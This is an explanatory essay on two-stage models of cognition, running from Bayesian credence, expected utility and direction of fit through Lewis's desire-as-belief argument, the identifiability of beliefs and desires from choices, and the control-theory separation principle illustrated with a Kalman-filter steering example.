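# Two-stage models of cognition: how minds separate modelling the world from planning, and where motivation enters

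## The two-stage picture and the claims it makes

In a two-stage model of cognition, the mind first works out what the facts are, and then works out what to do given what it wants. Many philosophers, economists and psychologists take some version of this model for granted, and it usually comes with the advice that people should not let what they want influence what they believe.

Someone going for a walk is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.4. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance that lowers the walker's utility by 1 whether or not it rains, and getting wet lowers it by 5. Leaving the umbrella at home loses 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, so the walker should carry it. The same is true whenever 5 times the probability of rain exceeds 1, which means whenever the probability exceeds 0.2.

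The 0.4 is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It has to come from somewhere, and the standard account of how evidence should move a credence is Bayes's rule. Suppose that at this time of year it rains on a quarter of days, and that the morning sky is grey on 80% of the days that turn wet but only 40% of the days that stay dry. The walker looks out and sees grey. Then

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{grey}) = \frac{P(\text{grey}\mid\text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{grey})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.75} = 0.4$$

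The 0.25 is the prior, the credence before the evidence arrives, and the 0.4 is the posterior. The calculation does not depend on whether getting wet is unpleasant.

The costs are *utilities* with a minus sign in front: numbers for how much an agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which also teaches the subject with an umbrella, defines the expected utility of an act A as a weighted average over the possible outcomes o:

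$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total, as the walker did when comparing −1 with −2. The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. If getting wet lowered utility by 2 instead of 5, the walker would still rank the outcomes the same way (dry and unburdened, then dry with an umbrella, then wet). But leaving the umbrella would lose only 0.8 on average, less than the 1 lost by carrying it, so the walker should leave it at home.

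| Quantity | In the example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior credence in rain | 0.25 | Working out the facts |
| Chance of a grey sky on wet and on dry days | 0.8 and 0.4 | Working out the facts |
| Posterior credence in rain | 0.4 | Result of working out the facts, handed on to planning |
| Utilities of carrying and of getting wet | −1 and −5 | Planning |
| Expected utilities of carrying and of leaving | −1 and −2 | Planning |
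| Credence at which carrying becomes worthwhile | 0.2 | Planning |

Either side of the table can change without affecting the other. If the walker wears a silk suit, so that getting wet costs 20, the threshold falls to 0.05 while the credence stays at 0.4. If the walker is in ordinary clothes and the sky is clear instead of grey, the credence falls to 0.1 while the costs stay the same, and the walker leaves the umbrella at home.

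A *world model* is a system's representation of how things are and of what would follow from each action. The walker's world model includes both the 0.4 and the fact that umbrellas keep rain off. Without that fact, the walker couldn't use the 0.4 to decide anything. A *planner* is the process that uses a world model and a set of desires to choose actions.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually explain why credences are separate from utilities with a metaphor, the *direction of fit*. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires are satisfied when the world changes to match them.

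The best-known illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's, from 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both papers but the man has bought margarine. The detective's record is wrong, and the detective should correct it. The man's mistake was in what he bought, not in his list, so crossing out "butter" when he gets home wouldn't correct it. Both papers can contain the same word, so the difference between them lies in what should change when they don't match the basket.

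The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts the attitudes into two camps along this line, with believing, suspecting and expecting in one and desiring, wishing and hoping in the other. In the umbrella case, a walker who goes on believing in rain under a cloudless evening sky has made an error. A walker who goes on wanting to be dry in a downpour has made none. (Whether the metaphor marks a real difference in kind is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

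### An old division and a modern statement of it

Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces the contest between reason and passion back at least to Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, and Hitchcock's *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* traces the model of action as belief plus desire to Aristotle. Modern writers quote the version in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason discovers what causes what, but the prospect of pleasure or pain moves us to act: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also held that a passion cannot be false, because it is not a copy of anything. In Hume's example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle a debt, but this desire has no effect on the total.

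Economists routinely separate beliefs from preferences. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992), published in *Econometrica*, describes the goal of deriving probabilities from choices as separating a person's beliefs from that person's preferences. Cognitive scientists tend to start from the action that beliefs and preferences produce together. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) write in *Belief* that people commonly take beliefs to be unified by their role in producing intentional action.

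The philosopher John Pollock, who also designed OSCAR, a software architecture for a rational agent, gave an unusually clear modern statement of the two-stage picture. He distinguished *epistemic cognition*, which is about what to believe, from *practical cognition*, which is about what to do. In *Rational Cognition*, he argued that the two can't be a single process, even though adopting a belief looks like one more thing that a person does. To decide what to do, an agent needs facts about its situation, which it gets from epistemic cognition. If every belief were itself the result of a practical decision, each decision would need earlier beliefs, and those would need earlier decisions, without end.

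Pollock's second argument is that ties in the evidence and ties between options call for different responses. If Jones reports that it is raining and Smith, whom the listener trusts equally, reports that it is not, the listener should suspend judgment. But an animal midway between two equally good bales of hay (Buridan's ass) should pick one at random and eat. The two responses are compatible. A walker who has heard both Jones and Smith might have a credence of 0.5 that it is raining, and would then take the umbrella without hesitation.

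These are good arguments against collapsing the two kinds of cognition into one, but they do much less to show that desires never influence beliefs. The regress rules out a mind in which *all* believing is a practical decision, but it allows one in which hopes influence some beliefs some of the time. Pollock didn't think the two kinds were cleanly separated either, since large parts of cognition serve both purposes. In *The Theoretical Basis*, he describes how practical cognition in OSCAR works by passing questions to epistemic cognition, which often cannot answer them by thinking alone. Someone who wants to know the time has to look at a clock, and looking is an action, so the question returns to practical cognition as a new goal. The "stages" therefore describe what each process supplies to the other, and they need not run in a single pass from first to last.

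### Three claims that travel together

People who accept the two-stage picture usually accept three claims at once:

- The *distinctness claim*: beliefs and desires are two kinds of state, neither reducible to the other.
- The *independence claim*: beliefs in fact form without input from desires.
- The *confinement claim*: desires ought to act only in planning and never on belief.

Evidence that sinks one of these can leave the others afloat, so it is worth seeing how they come apart.

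Hume held distinctness and rejected independence. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume, in *Of the influence of belief*, wrote that the passions are "very favourable to belief". The coward readily accepts every report of danger, because fear makes the idea of the danger more vivid, and a vivid idea wins assent more easily. (This isn't wishful thinking. The coward would much prefer the reports to be false.)

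Economists can write the same combination as a formula. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) presents a model that keeps probability and utility as separate functions, yet its decision maker's beliefs tilt towards the states with higher utility. In a related model by Mayraz, which the paper discusses, the weight on each state is proportional to e^(u/δ), where u is the utility of the act in that state and a smaller δ means a stronger tilt. For the walker who is thinking of leaving the umbrella behind, with δ set at 5, rain has utility −5 and gets a weight of about 0.37, while dry weather has utility 0 and gets a weight of 1. Multiplying the undistorted probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 by these weights, then rescaling so that they sum to one, gives a credence in rain of 0.197. That is just under the threshold, so a planner that uses this credence without correcting it leaves the umbrella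 at home.

The expected utility rule permits this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that concerns how an agent's attitudes cohere, not which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. The wishful walker has chosen the better act given a credence of 0.197. So the formula's separate terms for probability and utility are no evidence that the two are independent.

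Independence can also hold when confinement does not. Suppose a patient takes her estimate of her chance of recovery, 10%, straight from the survival tables, and hope doesn't influence it. Independence is true of her. Her friends might still think she ought to be more hopeful than the tables allow, perhaps because hope would help her through the treatment. If they are right, confinement is false, even though she has never broken it. Ordinary people may well agree with the friends in some cases. *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning*, a study of how lay people think about belief, discusses norms that justify or even demand *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

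The most common position is probably confinement without independence, the reverse of the patient's case. Anyone who scolds a friend for wishful thinking assumes that it happens and that it shouldn't. Decision theorists are used to this gap between what people do and what they should do. Expected utility theory mispredicts many real choices, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that does not settle whether people should follow it.

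### Where motivation can enter

The claim that motivation influences thinking is too vague to argue about unless we specify where. Motivation can enter in four places: *inquiry* (what evidence a person gathers), *representation* (what a person models, and in which categories), *credence* (how strongly a person believes something on given evidence) and *action* (how strongly a person must believe something before acting on it).

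Nobody disputes that desires influence action, which is where the two-stage picture places them. A parent phones the doctor about a rash that is almost certainly nothing, because even a small chance of something serious is reason enough to call when a child's health is at stake. This influence makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. A walker with an umbrella may think rain fairly likely, or may think it unlikely but want to protect a silk suit, and an onlooker who sees only the umbrella cannot tell which. The dispute is over whether desires also enter at the other three points.

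Motivation biases inquiry less through the decision to start looking than through the decision to stop. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* uses the example of buying a house, where the buyer has no fixed number of houses to compare and must decide when they have seen enough. A buyer who has fallen for the third house may stop there, before a visit on a wet day that would have revealed the damp. Such a buyer could weigh all the evidence they have fairly and still reach a biased conclusion, because the evidence they gathered is one-sided.

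What people do affects what they represent. A cyclist's mental map of a town includes the hills, while a driver's map of the same town includes the car parks. Both maps can be accurate, but each leaves out things that matter less to what its owner does. Some selection of this kind is unavoidable. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock calculated that a world described by just 300 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible states. That is roughly 10⁹⁰, twelve orders of magnitude more than an estimate of the number of elementary particles in the universe. No agent can plan for each state separately. It has to ignore most differences between states, assuming that they don't affect how it should behave, and which differences it can ignore depends partly on its goals.

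The fiercest dispute is over credence. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, give the examples of parents who insist that their children are unusually gifted and dieters who insist that a couple of scoops of ice cream won't hurt. If a parent and a neutral teacher see the same school report and the parent is more impressed, it is natural to suspect that love is part of the reason. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Mindful Economics*, treat such cases as ordinary economic behaviour, in which people hold some beliefs, such as confidence in their own abilities, religious faith and political ideology, partly because they value holding them.

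But a match between what people want and what they believe is weak evidence on its own that the desire shaped the belief. The parent has also watched the child for years and may know more than the teacher. The same problem comes up in politics, where *The Fake News Effect* (2020) separates three explanations of why Democrats and Republicans disagree. They may start from different priors, or they may follow different news sources and find different arguments informative, and both of these can be consistent with Bayes's rule. Only the third, in which people distort the inference itself towards the states they find attractive, breaches the two-stage separation by letting motivation affect credence. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether this happens. Early researchers took it for granted that people can believe things because they want to, as the psychologist Kunda (1990) recounts,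 but in the 1970s both that view and the research behind it came under concentrated attack.

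## Whether beliefs and desires are two kinds of state

The best-known modern argument for the distinctness claim comes from the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith published it in the journal *Mind* in 1987, as a defence of the Humean theory of motivation, on which a belief never moves anyone to act without help from a desire. A shorter version by Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, comes to this:

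1. Anyone who has a motive has a goal.
2. Having a goal is a state with world-to-mind fit: the world should change to match it.
3. Beliefs have the opposite fit.
4. Desires are the only states with world-to-mind fit.
5. So every motive includes a desire, and no belief can take the desire's place.

A thirsty woman who believes there is water in the fridge gets up and goes to the kitchen. Her flatmate, who isn't thirsty, has the same belief and stays on the sofa. Smith argues that no belief, even one about what is right, can move someone to act without a desire.

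Smith concedes more to his opponents in the first premise than he seems to. Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard held that reason can move people. On a view like Nagel's, someone who believes that a stranger wants something, and that she could help bring it about, may be irrational if she doesn't come to want to help. Smith allows that reason might make such a demand, but denies that the belief would be her *motive* for the new desire. Similarly, if she believes that it is Tuesday and that the bins go out on Tuesdays, she concludes that the bins go out today, but nobody would call the first two beliefs her motives for the third. So Smith can accept that a belief produces a desire which then produces an action, and his argument rules out only a belief producing an action without a desire. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply that *Mind* published later the same year, objected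 that Smith had neither identified nor settled the central issue between the two sides.

The fourth premise depends on how much "desire" covers. When Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum state the Humean theory in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, they use "desire" for any attitude in favour of something, including the judgment that an act is dutiful. The premise is easy to accept on this broad reading, but judging that an act is dutiful looks a lot like believing something. If desires are only urges and cravings, people plainly act without them, as when they go to the dentist. Smith needs a reading between these two, and he has to get it from direction of fit.

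### Whether fit can tell them apart

Smith later turned the metaphor into a test. When a person has a perception with the content that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to survive and to dispose the person to make p true. When the thirsty woman sees an empty shelf in the fridge, she stops believing that there is water there, but she still wants some, so she goes to the shop.

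Smith's test gives wrong answers in several cases described by Sobel and Copp (2001) in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what looks like a puddle ahead but still believes, without any doubt, that the road is dry. Fred sees enormous black clouds and admits that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are winning, and stops wanting them to win when they fall behind. By Smith's test, Fred's belief looks like a desire and Sue's desire looks like a belief.

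Requiring that the person take the perception to be accurate would make the test for belief circular, because taking a perception to be accurate is itself believing something. Sobel and Copp find the same circularity when philosophers appeal to what beliefs ought to do instead of what they do. One such rule says that a belief ought to be true, while a desire may be unsatisfied without fault. Its defenders must then explain why a belief that matches the world is *true* while a desire that matches it is merely *satisfied*, which is the difference the rule was supposed to explain.

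This is a serious problem for anyone trying to define belief and desire separately in simpler terms, but less so for the claim that they are two kinds of state. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can define the two together by how they jointly link perception to action. People also learn "buying" and "selling" together, and that doesn't make buying a kind of selling. This approach can also explain the driver, whose other beliefs about hot roads account for why she doesn't respond to the sight of water. But it assumes that the joint effects of a belief and a desire are enough to tell them apart, and decision theory gives reasons to doubt that.

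### States that face both ways

Some philosophers think a single state can have both directions of fit. J. E. J. Altham called such states *besires*. The usual candidate is a moral judgment. When a man judges that he ought to visit his sick uncle, his judgment seems to be both an opinion, which could be mistaken, and a motivation to visit.

One objection is that besires are incoherent, because a besire would have to disappear when the man notices that he hasn't visited his uncle, but also persist to make him visit. But the two directions of fit can apply to different contents. The state is supposed to match the facts about whether he *ought* to visit, and to bring about his *visiting*.

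Humeans have a better argument from severe depression. A man with severe depression may still judge that he ought to go but feel no motivation to. If the judgement can outlast the motivation, it is natural to think that they were two states all along. A defender of besires can reply that the depressed man has lost his besire and now has an ordinary belief that he would express in the same words. This reply is consistent, but it explains nothing that a belief and a separate desire don't already explain. Appetites may provide better support for besires. *Appetitive besires and the fuss about fit* defends besires with the hypothesis that desires like hunger are a mode of perceptual experience. To a hungry person, the bread on the table looks like something to eat, and it isn't obvious that this experience divides into a description of the bread and an urge to eat it.

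The case for two-way states is stronger in animals. Ruth Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed creature in the Doctor Dolittle stories. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) starts from a hen that finds food and calls her chicks. Millikan's definitions rest on biological function, which is roughly what earlier things of a type did that explains why the type still exists. A representation is *directive* if its function is to bring about what it represents, and *descriptive* if some condition has to hold for the response to it to work as designed. The hen's call is both, because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, and it can feed them only if there is food where the hen is. Millikan assumes, plausibly, that a chick runs when it hears the call, without first forming the belief that there is food over there, retrieving its desire to eat,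 and inferring that it should go.

Such a call is simpler than a belief joined to a desire. A purely descriptive state is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal, and a purely directive one is useless without facts to combine it with. An animal that has either must therefore also be capable of practical inference, which the chick can do without. Millikan expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, when a structure that did both jobs split into two specialised ones. What the animal gains from the split is flexibility. A creature with separate parts could hear the call, note where the food is, stay put because it is full, and go there an hour later. (Experimenters look for this kind of flexibility in rats by spoiling a food that the rats have learned to work for.)

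Honeybees are harder to classify. A returning bee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there. But there is evidence that bees have a map of their surroundings, and a bee ignores a dance that indicates nectar where it has previously found a large body of water. Stored information about the landscape can therefore block the instruction, which is a first step towards a separate world model. Millikan still counts a mark for nectar on the bee's map as pushmi-pullyu, as long as the bee uses the mark only to fly to the nectar.

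Millikan thinks people have such states too, and that intentions are probably among them. Someone who has decided to go to Lisbon on Friday packs a bag on Thursday and turns down a dinner invitation for Friday. Her plan guides her packing, and it also represents where she will be on Friday, which is why she turns down the dinner. Millikan argues that a mind that evolved to store the plan twice, once for each use, would waste space. Social rules may work in the same way. A child who hears "We don't eat peas with our fingers" learns both what people do and what to do.

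Millikan's reading of the hen's call depends on a plausible guess about chicks, and her case for intentions is an argument from economy that no experiment supports. But even if she is right only about intentions, Smith's fourth premise is false, because an intention has world-to-mind fit without being purely a desire. The distinctness claim survives in a weaker form. Millikan accepts that people also have pure beliefs and pure desires, so there are still two kinds of state, but a mind can contain states that belong to neither kind.

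### Desires as beliefs about what is good

A stronger challenge to the distinction is that wanting something may just *be* believing that it would be good. David Lewis, who defended the Humean view, opens *Desire as belief* (1988) with a case that an opponent of that view might raise. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. A voter likes Neiss and can't stand Meane, but believes that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered, and votes for Meane. The belief about what is good seems to have moved the voter against all of the voter's desires.

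Lewis wrote A° (pronounced "A halo") for the proposition that A is good. He kept things simple by treating goodness as all or nothing, so that utilities run from 0 to 1. The view that desires are beliefs about the good then becomes an equation, which has to hold for every proposition A, whatever a rational person happens to have learned:

$$U(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

Lewis's refutation uses one further fact. The utility of A is an average over all the ways A could be true, which Lewis called worlds. It weights the value u(w) of each world w by how likely that world is if A is true:

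$$U(A) = \sum_{w} P(w\mid A)\,u(w)$$

Now suppose the person learns that A is true. Every P(w) becomes P(w | A), and conditioning on A a second time changes nothing. The values of the worlds haven't changed either. So the utility of A is the same after learning A as before. Writing the new utility and credence with a subscript A,

$$P(A^\circ\mid A) = P_A(A^\circ) = U_A(A) = U(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

The first step uses Bayes's rule, the second applies the equation after the person learns A, the third uses the fact about averages, and the fourth applies the equation before the person learns A. Together, the steps imply that A and A° must be independent, so learning that A is true must not change the person's confidence that A is good.

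Independence can hold at first, but new evidence can easily destroy it. Suppose A is the proposition that Meane gets the job, and the voter gives A and A° a credence of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. The equation makes U(A) equal to 1/2, and learning that Meane has the job would leave both sides at 1/2. Then the voter learns, from a source that reveals nothing else, that A and A° are not both true. Three combinations remain, each with a probability of 1/3, and A° is true only in the one where Meane is turned down. So P(A°) is 1/3, and by the equation so is U(A). If the voter now learns that Meane got the job, P(A°) falls to 0, so the equation requires U(A) to be 0, but U(A) ought to stay at 1/3.

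Others soon found similar results. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) concludes that the equation holds only for people who have no uncertainty or no preferences.

The arithmetic of the Meane case also suggests what went wrong. Once the voter knows that Meane's appointment won't be both real and good, there is nothing to hope for in it, and its utility should already be 0. The 1/3 comes from the possibility that the appointment would have been good and doesn't happen. Huw Price's reply, *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), was to make the belief conditional:

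$$U(A) = P(A^\circ\mid A)$$

This gives 0 both before and after the news, and Lewis's argument can never refute it, because learning A does not change any probability conditional on A. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, reached a more general version, that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. If goodness can only be 0 or 1, the expected goodness of A, given A, is P(A° | A). Broome argued that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this, and that neither needs Lewis's equation.

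Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the original equation but restrict what it applies to. They describe each possible world as a pair of a non-evaluative state (everything that happens in it) and an evaluative state (which things are good in it). They then consider a person whose credence in each world is their credence in its non-evaluative state multiplied by their credence in its evaluative state. Learning what happens never changes such a person's opinions about what is good, so Lewis's independence holds both before and after they learn it. The proposition that broke the equation in the Meane case, that A and A° are not both true, mixes fact and value, and Bradley and List exclude updates on such propositions.

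This works, but the independence is secure only when A settles all the facts. Whether it would be good for Meane to get the job depends partly on facts, such as how well Meane teaches, so A° is not purely a matter of value. Bradley and List think the least objectionable form of the thesis is confined to complete descriptions of the world. This is a severe restriction, because people's actual desires, such as for a job or a glass of water, are hardly ever for complete descriptions.

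For people whose opinions about fact and value are correlated, Bradley and List would give up Lewis's other premise, that learning A leaves the utility of A unchanged. Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce build this premise into their influential books on decision theory, and *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* also examines it. Bradley and List's example is a decathlete who is poor at the sprint and good at the high jump, and so prefers a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers. If she learned that she would do well in the sprint, she might prefer a standard that favours sprinters. Lewis can reply that she wants the same thing throughout, which is to count as a good athlete. The worlds in which she does are worth the same to her before and after the news, and only her opinion about which standard would make her a good athlete has changed.

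Lewis's opponent has other possible replies. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, consider the possibility that "good" is indexical, like "here", so that what it refers to depends partly on the user's state of mind. Learning something changes that state of mind, so A° then stands for a different proposition, and the two ends of Lewis's chain no longer concern the same thing. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that Lewis's opponent could instead adopt a version of causal decision theory, which values acts by what they would cause, or say that the refutation applies only to impossibly idealised agents.

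Lewis refuted one equation, but the idea behind it can be expressed by several consistent ones. None of them shows that desires are beliefs. An equation can link two quantities without making them one state, just as the pressure and temperature of a gas are linked but distinct. *Desire Expectation Invariance* points out that even a Humean can be committed to desire-as-belief. Someone who thinks that "good" means only "what I want" would expect their belief that a thing is good to match their desire for it, and would explain the belief by the desire.

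### Whether choices reveal the split

If beliefs and desires are two kinds of state that jointly produce choices, an observer should be able to infer each from the choices. Economists and decision theorists have tried hard to do this, with mixed results.

In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, from the 1960s, an agent ranks propositions by how much the agent would welcome their being true. The utility of "X or Y", when X and Y can't both be true, is the average of the two utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Set the scale so that the status quo, in which the agent learns nothing new, has utility 0. Good news is then positive and bad news negative. Now pick a number c and replace the agent's credences and utilities by

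$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(1 + c\,U(X)\bigr), \qquad U'(X) = \frac{U(X)}{1 + c\,U(X)}$$

The number c has to be small enough to keep 1 + cU(X) positive for every X. The new credences are still probabilities because P(X)U(X) adds up in the same way as P(X), and they sum to 1 because the status quo has utility 0. The factor 1 + cU(X) cancels when the new credence and utility are multiplied, so their product is the same as before and the new utilities also obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. The agent's ranking stays the same because u/(1 + cu) always increases with u. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far credences and utilities can be changed in this way without changing the ranking. No such change is possible only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then no c except 0 keeps all the credences positive.

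For example, a patient might be waiting for a test result. Good news and bad news are equally likely, with utilities of +1 and −1, and c is 0.5. The credence in good news becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its utility becomes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The credence in bad news becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its utility becomes −1/0.5 = −2. These can also be compared with a proposition about a fair coin.

| Proposition | Even-handed credence | Even-handed utility | Optimist's credence | Optimist's utility |
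|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The result is good, or it is bad and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The result is bad | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The optimist thinks good news three times as likely as bad and dreads the bad three times as much as he welcomes the good. The even-handed patient does neither. Both rank every proposition in the same order, so in Jeffrey's theory their preferences cannot distinguish them. The factor 1 + cU shifts credence towards pleasant outcomes, much as the exponential weights did for the wishful walker with the umbrella. The walker's decision changed because his utilities stayed fixed, whereas here the utilities change to offset the shift in credence.

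A side bet would not expose the optimist. Suppose each patient is offered a bet that, on the even-handed patient's scale, adds 0.2 to utility if the result is good and subtracts 0.2 if it is bad. The even-handed patient is indifferent, since 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0. The optimist's credence of 0.75 in winning seems to make the bet attractive, but that credence changes when the formula is applied to the whole case. With the bet in place, the optimist's credence in good news rises to 0.8, although the bet has no influence on the test, and the optimist's utilities are 0.75 for good news and −3 for bad. The total is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 3 = 0, so the optimist is indifferent as well.

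Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) rules that out from the start. Savage separated *states* of the world, which the agent can't influence, from *outcomes*, which the agent cares about, and treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. The probability of a state is the same whichever act the agent picks. An experimenter can measure the walker's credence in rain by offering a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if a ticket drawn at random from tickets numbered 1 to 100 is n or lower. If the walker is indifferent when n is 40, the credence is 0.4.

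Savage needed several assumptions for this to work in general. A person who prefers one outcome to another must prefer it in every state, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the person would rather bet on. The states must also be divisible as finely as the tickets divide the draw. From these assumptions and some more basic consistency requirements, Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities fits the person's preferences, together with utilities that depend only on outcomes.

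Savage's method depends heavily on the last condition. In a letter to Savage in 1971, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose the husband thinks her chance of survival is 0.5, and that money would be worth three times as much to him if she lived, because they could enjoy it together. He can choose either £100 if she survives or £100 if the number on the ticket is no higher than n. If £100 is worth 1 to him when she dies, the first offer is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the second is worth n/100 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = n/100 × 2. He is indifferent when n is 75, so Savage's method gives him a credence of 0.75, although he is no more hopeful than the even-handed patient.

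His preferences over such bets satisfy all of Savage's assumptions. He prefers more money to less whether his wife lives or dies, and he would rather bet on her survival than on her death whatever the prize. In general, anyone can divide the probability of a state by some positive number, multiply all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, without changing any preference between acts. Savage's probabilities are unique only if an outcome is worth the same in every state, and preferences between acts can't establish that it is.

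Savage could describe the outcomes more fully, so that "£100 with my wife alive" and "£100 after her death" count as different outcomes. But his method needs acts that deliver the same outcome in every state, and no act can deliver "£100 with my wife alive" in a state where she has died. Savage was willing to let people compare such impossible acts in imagination. Their reports may well be informative, but they are not evidence from actual choices.

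If beliefs and desires were nothing more than patterns of choice, there would be no fact about which patient is the optimist. Most people will find that hard to accept, since the two patients differ in ways that are easy to describe. If the result is bad, the optimist should be more surprised, having given it a credence of only 0.25. If the clinic's records show that half of such tests come back bad, and both patients have seen the records, the optimist's stated estimate will be out of line with them. (Statements can mislead, of course. Paying people for accurate ones brings back the husband's problem, because the payment may be worth more in one state than in another.)

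Both patients can follow Bayes's rule perfectly and still agree in every preference, so watching them learn from new evidence won't settle the question. Changing the stakes while leaving the evidence alone helps more. If the values of good and bad results change to +1.5 and −1.5, the even-handed patient's credence in good news stays at 0.5, while the optimist's, with c still at 0.5, rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Their choices will still match, so an experimenter needs another measure of credence to see the difference, such as surprise or a stated estimate that can be compared with a known frequency.

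## When estimating the facts can safely ignore what the agent wants

Observers often can't separate a person's credences from their utilities by watching their choices, but engineers can decide where to put each in the systems they build. To steer a ship, they usually design one part that estimates where the ship is and another that decides how to move it. The *separation principle* of control theory gives conditions under which this division doesn't worsen performance. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the best design is the best estimator, which ignores the costs, followed by the best controller for the same system without noise.

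### Steering by a noisy instrument

Suppose a helmsman wants to keep a boat on a straight line down the middle of a channel. Let x be the boat's distance to the right of the line in metres. At each step he moves the boat sideways by u, and a random gust moves it by w. He can't see the line, but he has an instrument whose reading y is off by a random error v:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

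The gusts and the instrument errors both follow bell curves with variance 1. His penalty at each step is qx² + u², where q sets how heavily being off the line counts relative to the effort of steering. To begin with, q is 1.

The best estimator here is the Kalman filter. The helmsman predicts the boat's position from his last estimate and his last action, and then moves this prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The fraction he moves it is the *estimator gain*. If P is the variance of the prediction's error, the gain is P/(P + 1), and the same expression gives the variance that remains after the reading. The next gust adds 1. In the long run P stops changing, so

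$$P = 1 + \frac{P}{P+1}$$

which gives P = 1.618 and a gain of 0.618.

For the controller, imagine that the helmsman can see the line. Let Kx² be the future cost that comes from starting x metres off it. He picks u to minimise u² + K(x + u)², and the answer is to steer back by a fraction K/(K + 1) of the distance. This fraction is the *control gain*, and K has to satisfy

$$K = q + \frac{K}{K+1}$$

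When q is 1, this is the same equation as before, so the control gain is also 0.618. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the general duality between estimation and control behind this match. An estimation problem has the same mathematics as a control problem in which cost weights replace the noise variances.

Now suppose the helmsman predicts that he is 3 metres to the right and the instrument reads 5.

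| Situation | Estimator gain | Control gain | Estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variances and weights are 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 4.24 m right | 2.62 m left |
| Weight on being off the line rises to 10 | 0.618 | 0.916 | 4.24 m right | 3.88 m left |
| Variance of the instrument's error rises to 10 | 0.270 | 0.618 | 3.54 m right | 2.19 m left |

If rocks make it ten times as important to stay on the line, the helmsman should steer harder, but his estimate of his position should stay the same. If the instrument gets worse, he should trust it less when estimating his position, but still steer the same way for a given estimate.

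There are two reasons why this works. The helmsman knows how he has steered, so his steering shifts the boat and his prediction by the same amount:

$$x_{t+1} - (\hat{x}_t + u_t) = (x_t - \hat{x}_t) + w_t$$

The action u cancels out, so no way of steering can make his estimates better or worse. Because the costs are squares, the expected cost of being off the line depends on the square of the estimated distance plus the variance of the estimate's error, and he can change only the first term. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves the general theorem in a similar way, by rewriting the expected cost as a part that no controller can affect plus a square that the best controller reduces to zero.

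The result is less obvious than the boat example suggests. As *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) points out, the actions depend on the readings, but the readings also depend on the actions, so a proof has to rule out that some nonlinear way of steering could extract extra information. Some early treatments overlooked this.

A helmsman who halved his estimates because he would like to be on the line would steer only half as far as he should. (If he also doubled his control gain, he would steer perfectly, so his steering alone wouldn't reveal the distortion. The optimistic patient's utilities concealed his optimism in the same way.)

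Most decisions don't have quadratic costs, and then a single best estimate is not enough. The likeliest outcome on the walker's grey morning is that it stays dry, but the walker should still carry an umbrella because of the 0.4 chance of rain. In the general form of the principle, which *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) sets out, the estimator hands over a whole probability distribution. If b(s) is the agent's credence that the hidden state is s, then after taking action a and observing o, its new credence in s′ is

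$$b'(s') \propto P(o\mid s')\sum_{s} P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

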